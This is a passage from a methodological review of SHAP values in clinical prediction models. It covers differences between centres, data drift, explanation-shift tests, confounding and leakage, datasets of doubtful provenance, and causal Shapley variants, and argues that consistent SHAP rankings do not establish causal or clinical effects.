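Of the four studies, only Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, calculated confidence intervals for the differences in SHAP values between centres. They predicted low muscle mass in people with rheumatoid arthritis, using 645 participants in NHANES, an American health survey, and 615 patients at a Chinese hospital. For each feature, they subtracted the mean absolute SHAP value at the hospital from the value in NHANES and calculated a bootstrap interval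 for the difference. Body mass index (BMI) had more influence at the hospital, while albumin, creatinine and age had more influence in NHANES. All four intervals excluded zero.

This method can detect that a feature moves predictions further at one centre than at another, but it can't explain why. The SHAP values here were computed on the training set, which included patients from both centres. The test set contained only patients enrolled from January 2024, which excludes all the NHANES participants, so the test AUC of 0.848 measures performance only at the hospital. The cross-validated AUC of 0.921 is doubtful because it comes from a weighted average of four models that each scored between 0.75 and 0.77, and a jump of that size suggests leakage.

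Zhou and colleagues checked whether each feature had the same direction of effect at both centres by calculating the share of patients whose SHAP value for that feature was above zero. This share doesn't show whether higher values of the feature raise or lower the predicted risk. In the made-up example, the share for age is one third at hospital A and two thirds at hospital B, although older age raises the predicted risk equally at both. Zhou and colleagues describe creatinine as "largely positive" on this measure, but report from their summary plot that higher creatinine lowers the predicted risk. Comparing the colours in the two centres' summary plots would have shown whether each feature's direction was the same.

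The two centres also defined the outcome differently. The NHANES definition divides limb muscle mass by BMI, so a high BMI makes a person more likely to count as having low muscle mass. The hospital definition divides it by height squared, and heavier people usually have more muscle, so a person with a low BMI is more likely to meet that definition. These differing definitions build concept shift into the data. The model linked both low and high BMI to higher risk, which the researchers attribute to two forms of muscle loss in rheumatoid arthritis. Mixing the two definitions could produce the same pattern. Fitting a separate model at each centre would be a simple way to test this.

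### Tracking SHAP values over time

*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) tracks weekly SHAP values for an XGBoost model that predicts which patients an emergency department in Southampton, England, will admit. The model, trained on 40,309 attendances, had an AUC of 0.856 on 37,367 later attendances before the first national lockdown and 0.826 on 4,726 after the lockdown began.

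Respiration rate, arrival mode and the triage discriminator (a detailed category that staff choose when assessing urgency) became more important during the pandemic, while the number of existing illnesses and the two fields for the patient's main complaint became less important. The researchers linked many of these changes to events in the department. Fewer people walked in with minor injuries, and staff recorded vital signs more often. The record system had no Covid-19 category at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the specific symptoms in the triage discriminator.

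Some features had already become more important before the lockdown, when the weekly AUC had not clearly fallen. SHAP values can also be calculated as soon as a patient's features are available, whereas the AUC can't be calculated until outcomes are known. That delay matters little for hospital admission, but a model of two-year survival could be wrong for two years before anyone could detect the problem from its AUC. Duckworth and colleagues also found that respiration rate became more important in December 2019, possibly because of flu, and suggest that tracking it could give early warning of an outbreak, although two peaks in 13 months of data are weak evidence for this.

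Each patient's absolute SHAP values were scaled to add up to one, so that a general rise in predicted risk would not make every feature look more important. However, a change in one feature's SHAP values then alters the shares of all the others. Between hospitals A and B, creatinine's average share falls from 63% to 57% only because the patients at B are older, which increases age's share. Plotting the unscaled values as well would show which feature had changed.

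Duckworth and colleagues argue that if performance falls while the scaled SHAP values stay stable, the cause is concept shift. This fits hospital C, but average SHAP values can also stay the same when the patients change, if gains in one group offset losses in another. A change in SHAP values doesn't rule out concept shift either. In Southampton, both the SHAP values and the AUC changed, so they can't tell how much of the fall in AUC came from each kind of shift. They acknowledge that they can't formally detect concept shift. Computing SHAP values for the model's loss instead of its output, as in the operating room experiment, uses the outcomes needed to look for concept shift.

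### Testing for explanation shift

Looking at weekly charts leaves open how large a change has to be before it matters. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose a test that compares all the features at once:

1. Fit the clinical model to the training set.
2. Compute SHAP values for held-out patients from the original source and for the new patients.
3. Train a second classifier to tell from a patient's SHAP values which of the two groups the patient belongs to.
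4. Measure its AUC on patients it was not trained on. An AUC near 0.5 means it can't tell the groups apart.
5. If the AUC is clearly higher, use the second classifier's coefficients to see which features differ.

Using held-out patients in step 2 prevents memorisation of the training set from looking like a shift.

Testing the SHAP values has advantages over testing the features or the predictions directly. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no bearing on the outcome. A test on the feature flagged the shift, but a test on the SHAP values did not. In another, one feature rose and another fell by the same amount, which left the distribution of predictions unchanged. A test on the SHAP values detected this change, but a test on the predictions did not.

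The test can also detect a change in how features vary together. In a third simulation, the outcome depended on x1 × x2, and the correlation between the two features rose from 0 to 0.2 while each kept its own distribution. Separate tests on the two features found no significant difference (P = 0.33 and 0.60), but their SHAP values clearly differed. The mean of x1 × x2 rises from 0 to 0.2, and SHAP splits this increase equally between the features, so each one's mean SHAP value rises by about 0.1.

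They also tried the method on US census survey data, using a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. Among people surveyed in 2018, the second classifier performed worst on Californians and best on Puerto Ricans, for whom citizenship status differed most.

The test detects covariate shift that affects the model's predictions, whether or not the shift harms the model's performance. The second classifier would have an AUC of 0.78 when comparing hospitals A and B, although the clinical model works equally well at both. Its AUC would be 0.5 when comparing A with either C or D, where the clinical model has failed. Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't detect concept shift, because detecting it requires the new patients' outcomes.

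Their second classifier is a logistic regression, which mostly picks up differences in average SHAP values. It would miss a feature whose values became twice as spread out around the same average, so a tree-based classifier is safer when there are enough patients. Small external sets are a problem for both. If Cheng and colleagues had compared their 170 test patients with their 126 external patients, using half of each group to train the second classifier, its AUC could have fallen between about 0.41 and 0.59 by chance.

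## Why a consistent feature effect may not be causal or clinically meaningful

A feature can have matching SHAP values in the training and test sets, across refits and at several hospitals, and still have no effect on the outcome. "High creatinine raises the risk of death" can mean three things:

1. The model predicts a higher risk when the creatinine value entered is higher.
2. Patients with high creatinine die more often than other patients.
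3. Lowering a patient's creatinine would make that patient less likely to die.

SHAP values directly describe only how features contribute to the model's predictions. Permutation importance and other checks that use observed outcomes test whether a feature helps predict the outcome in new patients. A claim about the effect of lowering creatinine is causal, so it needs a randomised trial or a causal analysis of observational data. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods such as SHAP describe patterns in the data used to build a model but do not explain why the outcome happens.

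### A large SHAP value without any causal effect

In a made-up population of 1,000 people, diabetes causes kidney disease and is also the reason doctors prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys.

| Group | People | People with kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, takes insulin | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Diabetes, no insulin | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| No diabetes, no insulin | 750 | 75 (10%) |

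The researchers did not record diabetes, so their model's only feature is insulin use. It predicts a risk of 0.50 for people who take insulin and 0.125 for everyone else (100 cases among 800 people). The baseline is 0.20, so the SHAP value of insulin use is 0.30 for people who take it and −0.075 for those who don't. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.12.

In a large study, these values will be nearly the same in every split and refit. Insulin also passes the outcome-aware checks because it predicts kidney disease. Shuffling it increases the average squared error by 0.045 in both the training and test sets.

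If doctors stopped prescribing insulin to the 200 people who take it, the model would predict 25 cases of kidney disease among them instead of 100. There would still be 100 cases, and untreated diabetes would endanger the patients. This is an example of confounding, because an unrecorded third factor, diabetes, causes both insulin use and kidney disease. If the researchers added diabetes to the model, it would predict a risk of 0.50 for people with diabetes and 0.10 for the rest, and insulin's marginal SHAP value would be zero.

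Carriero and colleagues simulated a larger version of this problem by training an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to predict kidney disease from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80 in 100,000 new patients. Insulin ranked first in the SHAP summary plot, although it had no causal effect in the simulation. Smoking caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, but it ranked last because it added little once the model had the blood pressure information.

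In a simulation built so that age raised the risk of kidney disease, older age lowered the predicted risk. This reversal, called collider bias, arose because the data included only people in hospital, and both old age and kidney disease lead to admission. Suppose 20% of old people and 10% of young people have kidney disease. Hospitals admit 60% of old people with the disease and 50% of those without it, compared with 50% and 5% of young people. Among those admitted, 23% of the old and 53% of the young have kidney disease. Every training and test set drawn from hospital patients will contain the same reversed pattern, and using it is appropriate in a model for hospital patients.

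### Treatment that patients have already received

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known clinical example, a 1990s project that tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. One method learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients that treatment.

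Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma effect, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more transparent model to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features, 9,847 training patients and 4,352 test patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a reader can inspect every effect. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest. This model also linked asthma to a lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these two conditions, like those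 with asthma, had received earlier or more intensive care.

Comparing training and test patients could not have revealed this, because doctors had treated both groups in the same way. Removing the asthma effect would probably make the model slightly less accurate on the test set, where patients with asthma did die less often. Refitting the model without the asthma column might not fully remove the effect, because the model could recover some of the pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease.

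In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) describe such predictions as risks "under current care". A low predicted risk may mean that a patient needs little treatment, or that similar patients did well because they got a lot of it. The same problem affects QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period, so some people may appear low-risk because similar people later took the drug.

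Treatment can also look harmful. PREDICT, a New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people, gives one example patient an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years if she takes blood pressure medication. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues attribute this mostly to confounding, since earlier high blood pressure, which is not in the model, leads doctors to prescribe the drug and also raises the risk. A SHAP plot of this model would show medication increasing the predicted risk in every split.

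Mistaking a feature's effect for a causal one can influence policy. A model of Covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults in the UK gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, after accounting for features that included respiratory disease. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so the model probably attributed part of the harm from smoking to that feature. The researchers had warned against a causal reading, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France almost excluded smokers from its policies to shield vulnerable people.

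### Tests ordered because a doctor was worried

The presence of a test result can itself predict an outcome, because doctors order more tests for patients who look ill. In the pneumonia data, most patients have a blood urea nitrogen value of 0, which is impossible in a living person. The hospitals entered 0 when they had not measured the level or had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues' model gave these patients a lower risk.

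In a SHAP summary plot, these patients would be blue dots on the left of the urea row. A reader would conclude that very low urea protects against death, but the dots would reflect a doctor's impression that the patient looked well. The same pattern would appear in the test set because the same test-ordering habits produced both sets. At a hospital that measures urea in everyone, there would be no zeros, and the model would lose this information even if the patients were equally ill.

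Heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded value between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every rate in that range as normal. Adding a column that shows whether someone measured the value makes such patterns easier to see but doesn't remove them, because a model can use that column too.

### Leakage present in both sets

A leaked feature, such as the billing code for brain death, looks consistent in both the training and test plots and passes the outcome-aware checks. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* gives another example, blood tests taken after the outcome. To find such features, researchers have to compare when each value becomes available with when a doctor would use the model.

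Whether a feature is leakage can depend on the decision the model supports. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used records of 7,773 fertility treatment cycles to predict whether eggs collected in one cycle would lead to a live birth. Female age had the largest mean absolute SHAP value in the test set (0.494), followed by embryo quality (0.451). The AUC was 0.762 with the embryo data and 0.693 with only the features available before treatment, about the same as a simple logistic regression (0.691). The paper states that the full model could help a couple whose embryos already exist, but not a couple deciding whether to begin treatment.

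The embryo quality score includes a treatment decision, because its five levels combine the number of embryos transferred with the number that were high quality. A cycle with one high-quality embryo is at level 3, and a cycle with two is at level 5. A large SHAP value for "embryo quality" could therefore partly reflect how many embryos doctors transferred.

Data preparation can also leak information between the training and test sets. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* cites an audit in which creating artificial patients or rescaling features before the split inflated the AUC by up to 0.05, which is larger than most of the differences between algorithms in the pneumonia data.

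### Data of unknown origin

All of these routes assume that the rows describe real patients. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where users share data and compete to build models. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and could not verify that either dataset was authentic. According to QUT (2026), the Australian university where some of the researchers work, the datasets met none of the nine provenance criteria from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models.

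Gibson and colleagues found 125 prediction model studies based on these two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the studies. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations.

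Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes datasets with thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values. Duplicates make feature effects look more consistent between training and test patients than they should. If a record appears twice and the researchers randomly assign 80% of rows to training, the copy of a test row has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The model can then predict the test row's outcome from memory, and the two rows will have identical SHAP values. If someone generated the data with a formula, the formula will hold in every split, and the SHAP values may describe it accurately without revealing anything about patients.

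*Predictive modelling and identification of key risk factors for stroke* (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) uses the stroke dataset, which has 5,110 records. Hassan and colleagues list age, body mass index, glucose, heart disease, hypertension and marital status as the most influential features, and say their work uncovers previously unknown risk factors. Even in real data, marital status could be a proxy for age, as older people are more likely to have married. Hassan and colleagues describe the source as confidential, and say the records came from people in Bangladesh and the consulting firm McKinsey created the dataset. They also say 30% of 29,072 original records are public, which would be about 8,700 rather than 5,110.

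In April 2026, *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper based on the Kaggle data, probably this one, because its authors could not establish where the data came from or whether they were accurate. By late July the journal had retracted more papers, but the stroke dataset was still online, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). Earlier that month, a new preprint had justified using the dataset on the grounds that more than 100 research articles already had, a number taken from the work by Gibson's team that criticised the dataset.

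When many papers use one dataset, agreement between their SHAP rankings is weak evidence, even if the dataset is genuine. *Quantifying the imputation paradox* cites a finding that 71% of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 used the same 768 records from Pima women in Arizona. If those studies all rank glucose first, they have repeated one finding in the same women. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* handles doubtful data better. Its authors state that they cannot confirm whether their 1,000 public records describe real patients, and they use the dataset only to test methods.

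### Why a large SHAP value is not a large clinical effect

Even when a feature causes the outcome, its SHAP value does not measure how much the feature matters clinically. Fu and colleagues' value of 0.494 for age is probably in log-odds. A change of that size would raise a 40% chance to 52%, but a 5% chance only to 8%.

The ranking also favours common features over rare ones. In a linear model, a yes-or-no feature with a positive coefficient β that is present in a proportion p of patients has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2βp(1 − p). A condition with a coefficient of 2 can raise a patient's risk from 10% to 45%, but if 1% of patients have it, its mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.04. A feature with a coefficient of 0.2 raises a 10% risk only to 12%, but if half of patients have it, its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.10. The common feature therefore ranks higher, although a doctor treating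 someone with the rare condition should care much more about that condition.

Zero on a SHAP plot marks the average contribution in the background data, so it isn't a treatment threshold. In their pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues shifted each feature's curve so that its average over the training patients was zero. Without interactions, the shifted curve gives the feature's marginal SHAP values with the training patients as the background. The contribution of age was −0.27 for patients under 50, reached zero at about 70 and rose to 0.35 at 86. With only patients under 50 as the background, it would be zero until 50, 0.27 at 70 and 0.62 at 86. Every patient's predicted risk would stay the same, but the apparent threshold would move from about 70 to 50.

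A bend or jump in a curve may not have a biological cause, even though it doesn't depend on the choice of zero. Caruana and colleagues saw small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, since it could change people's activity, insurance and use of healthcare. At 86, doctors might treat patients differently, or the jump might be an artefact of the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes software for editing models of this type, and uses it to smooth out a sudden rise in pneumonia risk between ages 81 and 87. It notes that finding the true effect of age would require further causal experiments and analysis.

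Some clinical researchers read thresholds directly from SHAP plots. In *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a random forest to predict severe disability or death after a type of brain bleed, and planned to use SHAP plots to find "critical thresholds". Of their 254 patients, 56 had a poor outcome, and the published results imply that 17 of those were in the validation set, leaving 39 for training. A random forest's predictions change in steps at the values where its trees split, and with so few poor outcomes, those values could easily differ in another sample.

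A treatment threshold requires other information entirely: the patient's total risk, how much the treatment would reduce it, and the treatment's harms.

### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Two variants of the Shapley formula use assumptions about which features affect which. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give some feature orders more weight than others, instead of averaging over all of them equally:

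φᵢ = Σ w(π) [ v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i) ]

where the sum runs over every order π and the weights w(π) add up to 1. If age affects creatinine, a researcher can give weight only to orders in which age comes first, so that age gets credit for what it reveals about creatinine. Frye and colleagues call this the distal approach, because it favours root causes. Their proximate approach does the opposite and puts the more immediate cause first. Both keep local accuracy but give up symmetry.

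*Causal Shapley Values* instead changes v, defining v(S) as the average prediction after an intervention that sets the features in S to the patient's values. Setting the features in S also changes any features that depend on them but leaves their causes unchanged. Researchers can then separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features.

The made-up model that uses old age and high creatinine to predict death shows how much the assumptions matter. Half of the background patients are young with low creatinine and half are old with high creatinine, so the baseline is 0.45. The prediction being explained is a risk of 0.80 for an old patient with high creatinine.

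| Method | Assumption about the features | Age | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Conditional | None | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Asymmetric, distal | Age affects creatinine | 0.35 | 0 |
| Causal | Age affects creatinine | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Causal | A hidden factor affects both | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If age affects creatinine, setting a patient's age to old also raises creatinine, and the average prediction is 0.80. Setting creatinine to high does not change age, so the average prediction is 0.55. Averaging over the two orders of setting the features gives 0.30 for age, half of it direct and half through creatinine, and 0.05 for creatinine. If a hidden factor causes the correlation instead, changing age does not change creatinine, and the causal values equal the marginal ones.

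Asymmetric Shapley values need at least a partial causal order of the features, such as age and sex before all blood results. Causal Shapley values also require the researcher to state whether hidden factors affect several features at once. *shapr* (2025) describes an R and Python package with separate settings for the order and for this hidden confounding, both off by default. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) describes entering the order as a list of groups, each depending on the ones before it.

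Frye and colleagues tested their method on American census data, with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it carried information about marital status, occupation and working hours. A similar analysis of a clinical model could show that a feature such as poverty affects the prediction mainly through blood pressure and smoking.

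The most obvious objection is that researchers seldom know the causal structure. Frye and colleagues accept that a full causal graph is very rarely available, so they designed their method to work with part of one. But the table shows that one wrong assumption can double the value for age, and the data may not reveal the mistake. Some clinical relations also run in both directions. High blood pressure damages the kidneys, and damaged kidneys raise blood pressure, so a dataset with one row per patient may have no correct causal order for the two.

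Asymmetric values are also poorly suited to checking what a model relies on. In the table, they assign creatinine a value of zero although the model uses it directly.

The most important objection for clinical claims is that both methods still explain the prediction rather than the outcome. Specifying causal relations among the features cannot correct for an unrecorded cause. In the kidney disease example, insulin is the only feature in the model, so there is only one possible order and no other feature to adjust. Setting insulin to "yes" raises the average prediction from 0.20 to 0.50, so both methods give insulin a value of 0.30, the same as ordinary SHAP.

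### From SHAP rankings to clinical advice

Researchers differ in how much they claim from SHAP results. Fu and colleagues say that SHAP provides "clinically actionable" explanations, but the two features with the largest SHAP values in their model are the woman's age, which nobody can change, and an embryo score known only after treatment has begun. Luo and colleagues state that SHAP does not establish causality and that readers should treat their interpretations as hypotheses. Yet they describe their aims as finding dose-effect relationships and helping doctors choose individual treatment. They also altered the features of borderline patients to see how the prediction changed, but this shows only how the model behaves.

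In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) warn that a feature SHAP ranks as important may reflect confounding or a data artefact, and that causal claims require separate methods. Their main example is a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care, with sedative use among its top five features. Doctors sedate many of the sickest patients, who often also have catheters and long stays, so sedative use could predict infection even if sedatives don't cause it.

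Zhang and colleagues recommend a causal plausibility check, in which researchers compare the top features with established medical knowledge, ideally using a causal graph. A model fails if its explanations depend mainly on features without a plausible mechanism. The check would probably have caught the asthma effect, but it could miss a confounded feature if someone can think of a mechanism for it. It could also reject a useful model. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, the reversed effect of age correctly describes the hospital patients for whom the model would make predictions, even though it looks wrong.

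A common defence of SHAP plots is that they expose errors even if they cannot establish causes. The pneumonia work supports this. Inspecting the transparent model revealed the asthma effect, the strange coding of heart rate and the suspicious benefit of chest pain. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work, adds heart disease. Nobody had noticed the chest pain and heart disease effects in the 1990s because the rule-based system had not learned rules about them. The transparent model's curves were part of the model, while SHAP values are calculated afterwards, but a SHAP plot of a boosted tree model could reveal similar patterns.

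Clinicians caught these errors because they knew the effects ran in the wrong direction. The similarity between the training and test plots did not help them, and could even have made the asthma effect look more trustworthy. Plots are much less helpful when a misleading effect points in the expected direction. For instance, few doctors would be surprised to see sedatives linked to infection.

The other defence, that SHAP rankings suggest hypotheses, is reasonable if someone then tests them. A list of top features is an easy place to start, but it is biased towards common features and treatments that doctors give to very ill patients. To test one of these features, researchers need to choose the other variables so that they control for that feature's confounders and leave out its consequences. Carriero and colleagues point out that a model typically meets the conditions for a causal interpretation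 for at most one of its features. A SHAP plot with nine rows therefore can't be read as nine causal effects, even if the researchers chose the variables carefully for one of them.

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to support a treatment decision first name the decision, then predict each patient's risk with and without the treatment. Researchers can do this with ordinary prediction methods if they have data from randomised trials. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients, so researchers may need to apply causal methods to routine records and state their assumptions.

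Doctors might still make better decisions when they see SHAP values beside a prediction, but only a controlled study can show whether they do. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviews evidence on care around the time of surgery, drawn from two databases and published from January 2018 to March 2026. It reports that no prospective trial in this field has compared AI predictions with and without explanations to see whether patients do better. The search was targeted rather than exhaustive and didn't cover other areas of medicine.

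Wang and colleagues say that SHAP identifies "modifiable" targets during surgery. One study they review used data from 5,406 patients to predict low blood pressure after the start of anaesthesia, and SHAP ranked the anaesthetic drug highly as a feature. Anaesthetists choose drugs partly according to how frail a patient is, so changing the drug might not change the risk in the way its SHAP value would suggest.

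A useful trial would randomly assign doctors to see either the prediction alone or the prediction with its SHAP values, and measure both their decisions and their confidence. It should include cases like the asthma patients, where the model's explanation is accurate but acting on it would cause harm. If the explanations only made doctors more confident, they could lead to worse decisions in those cases.
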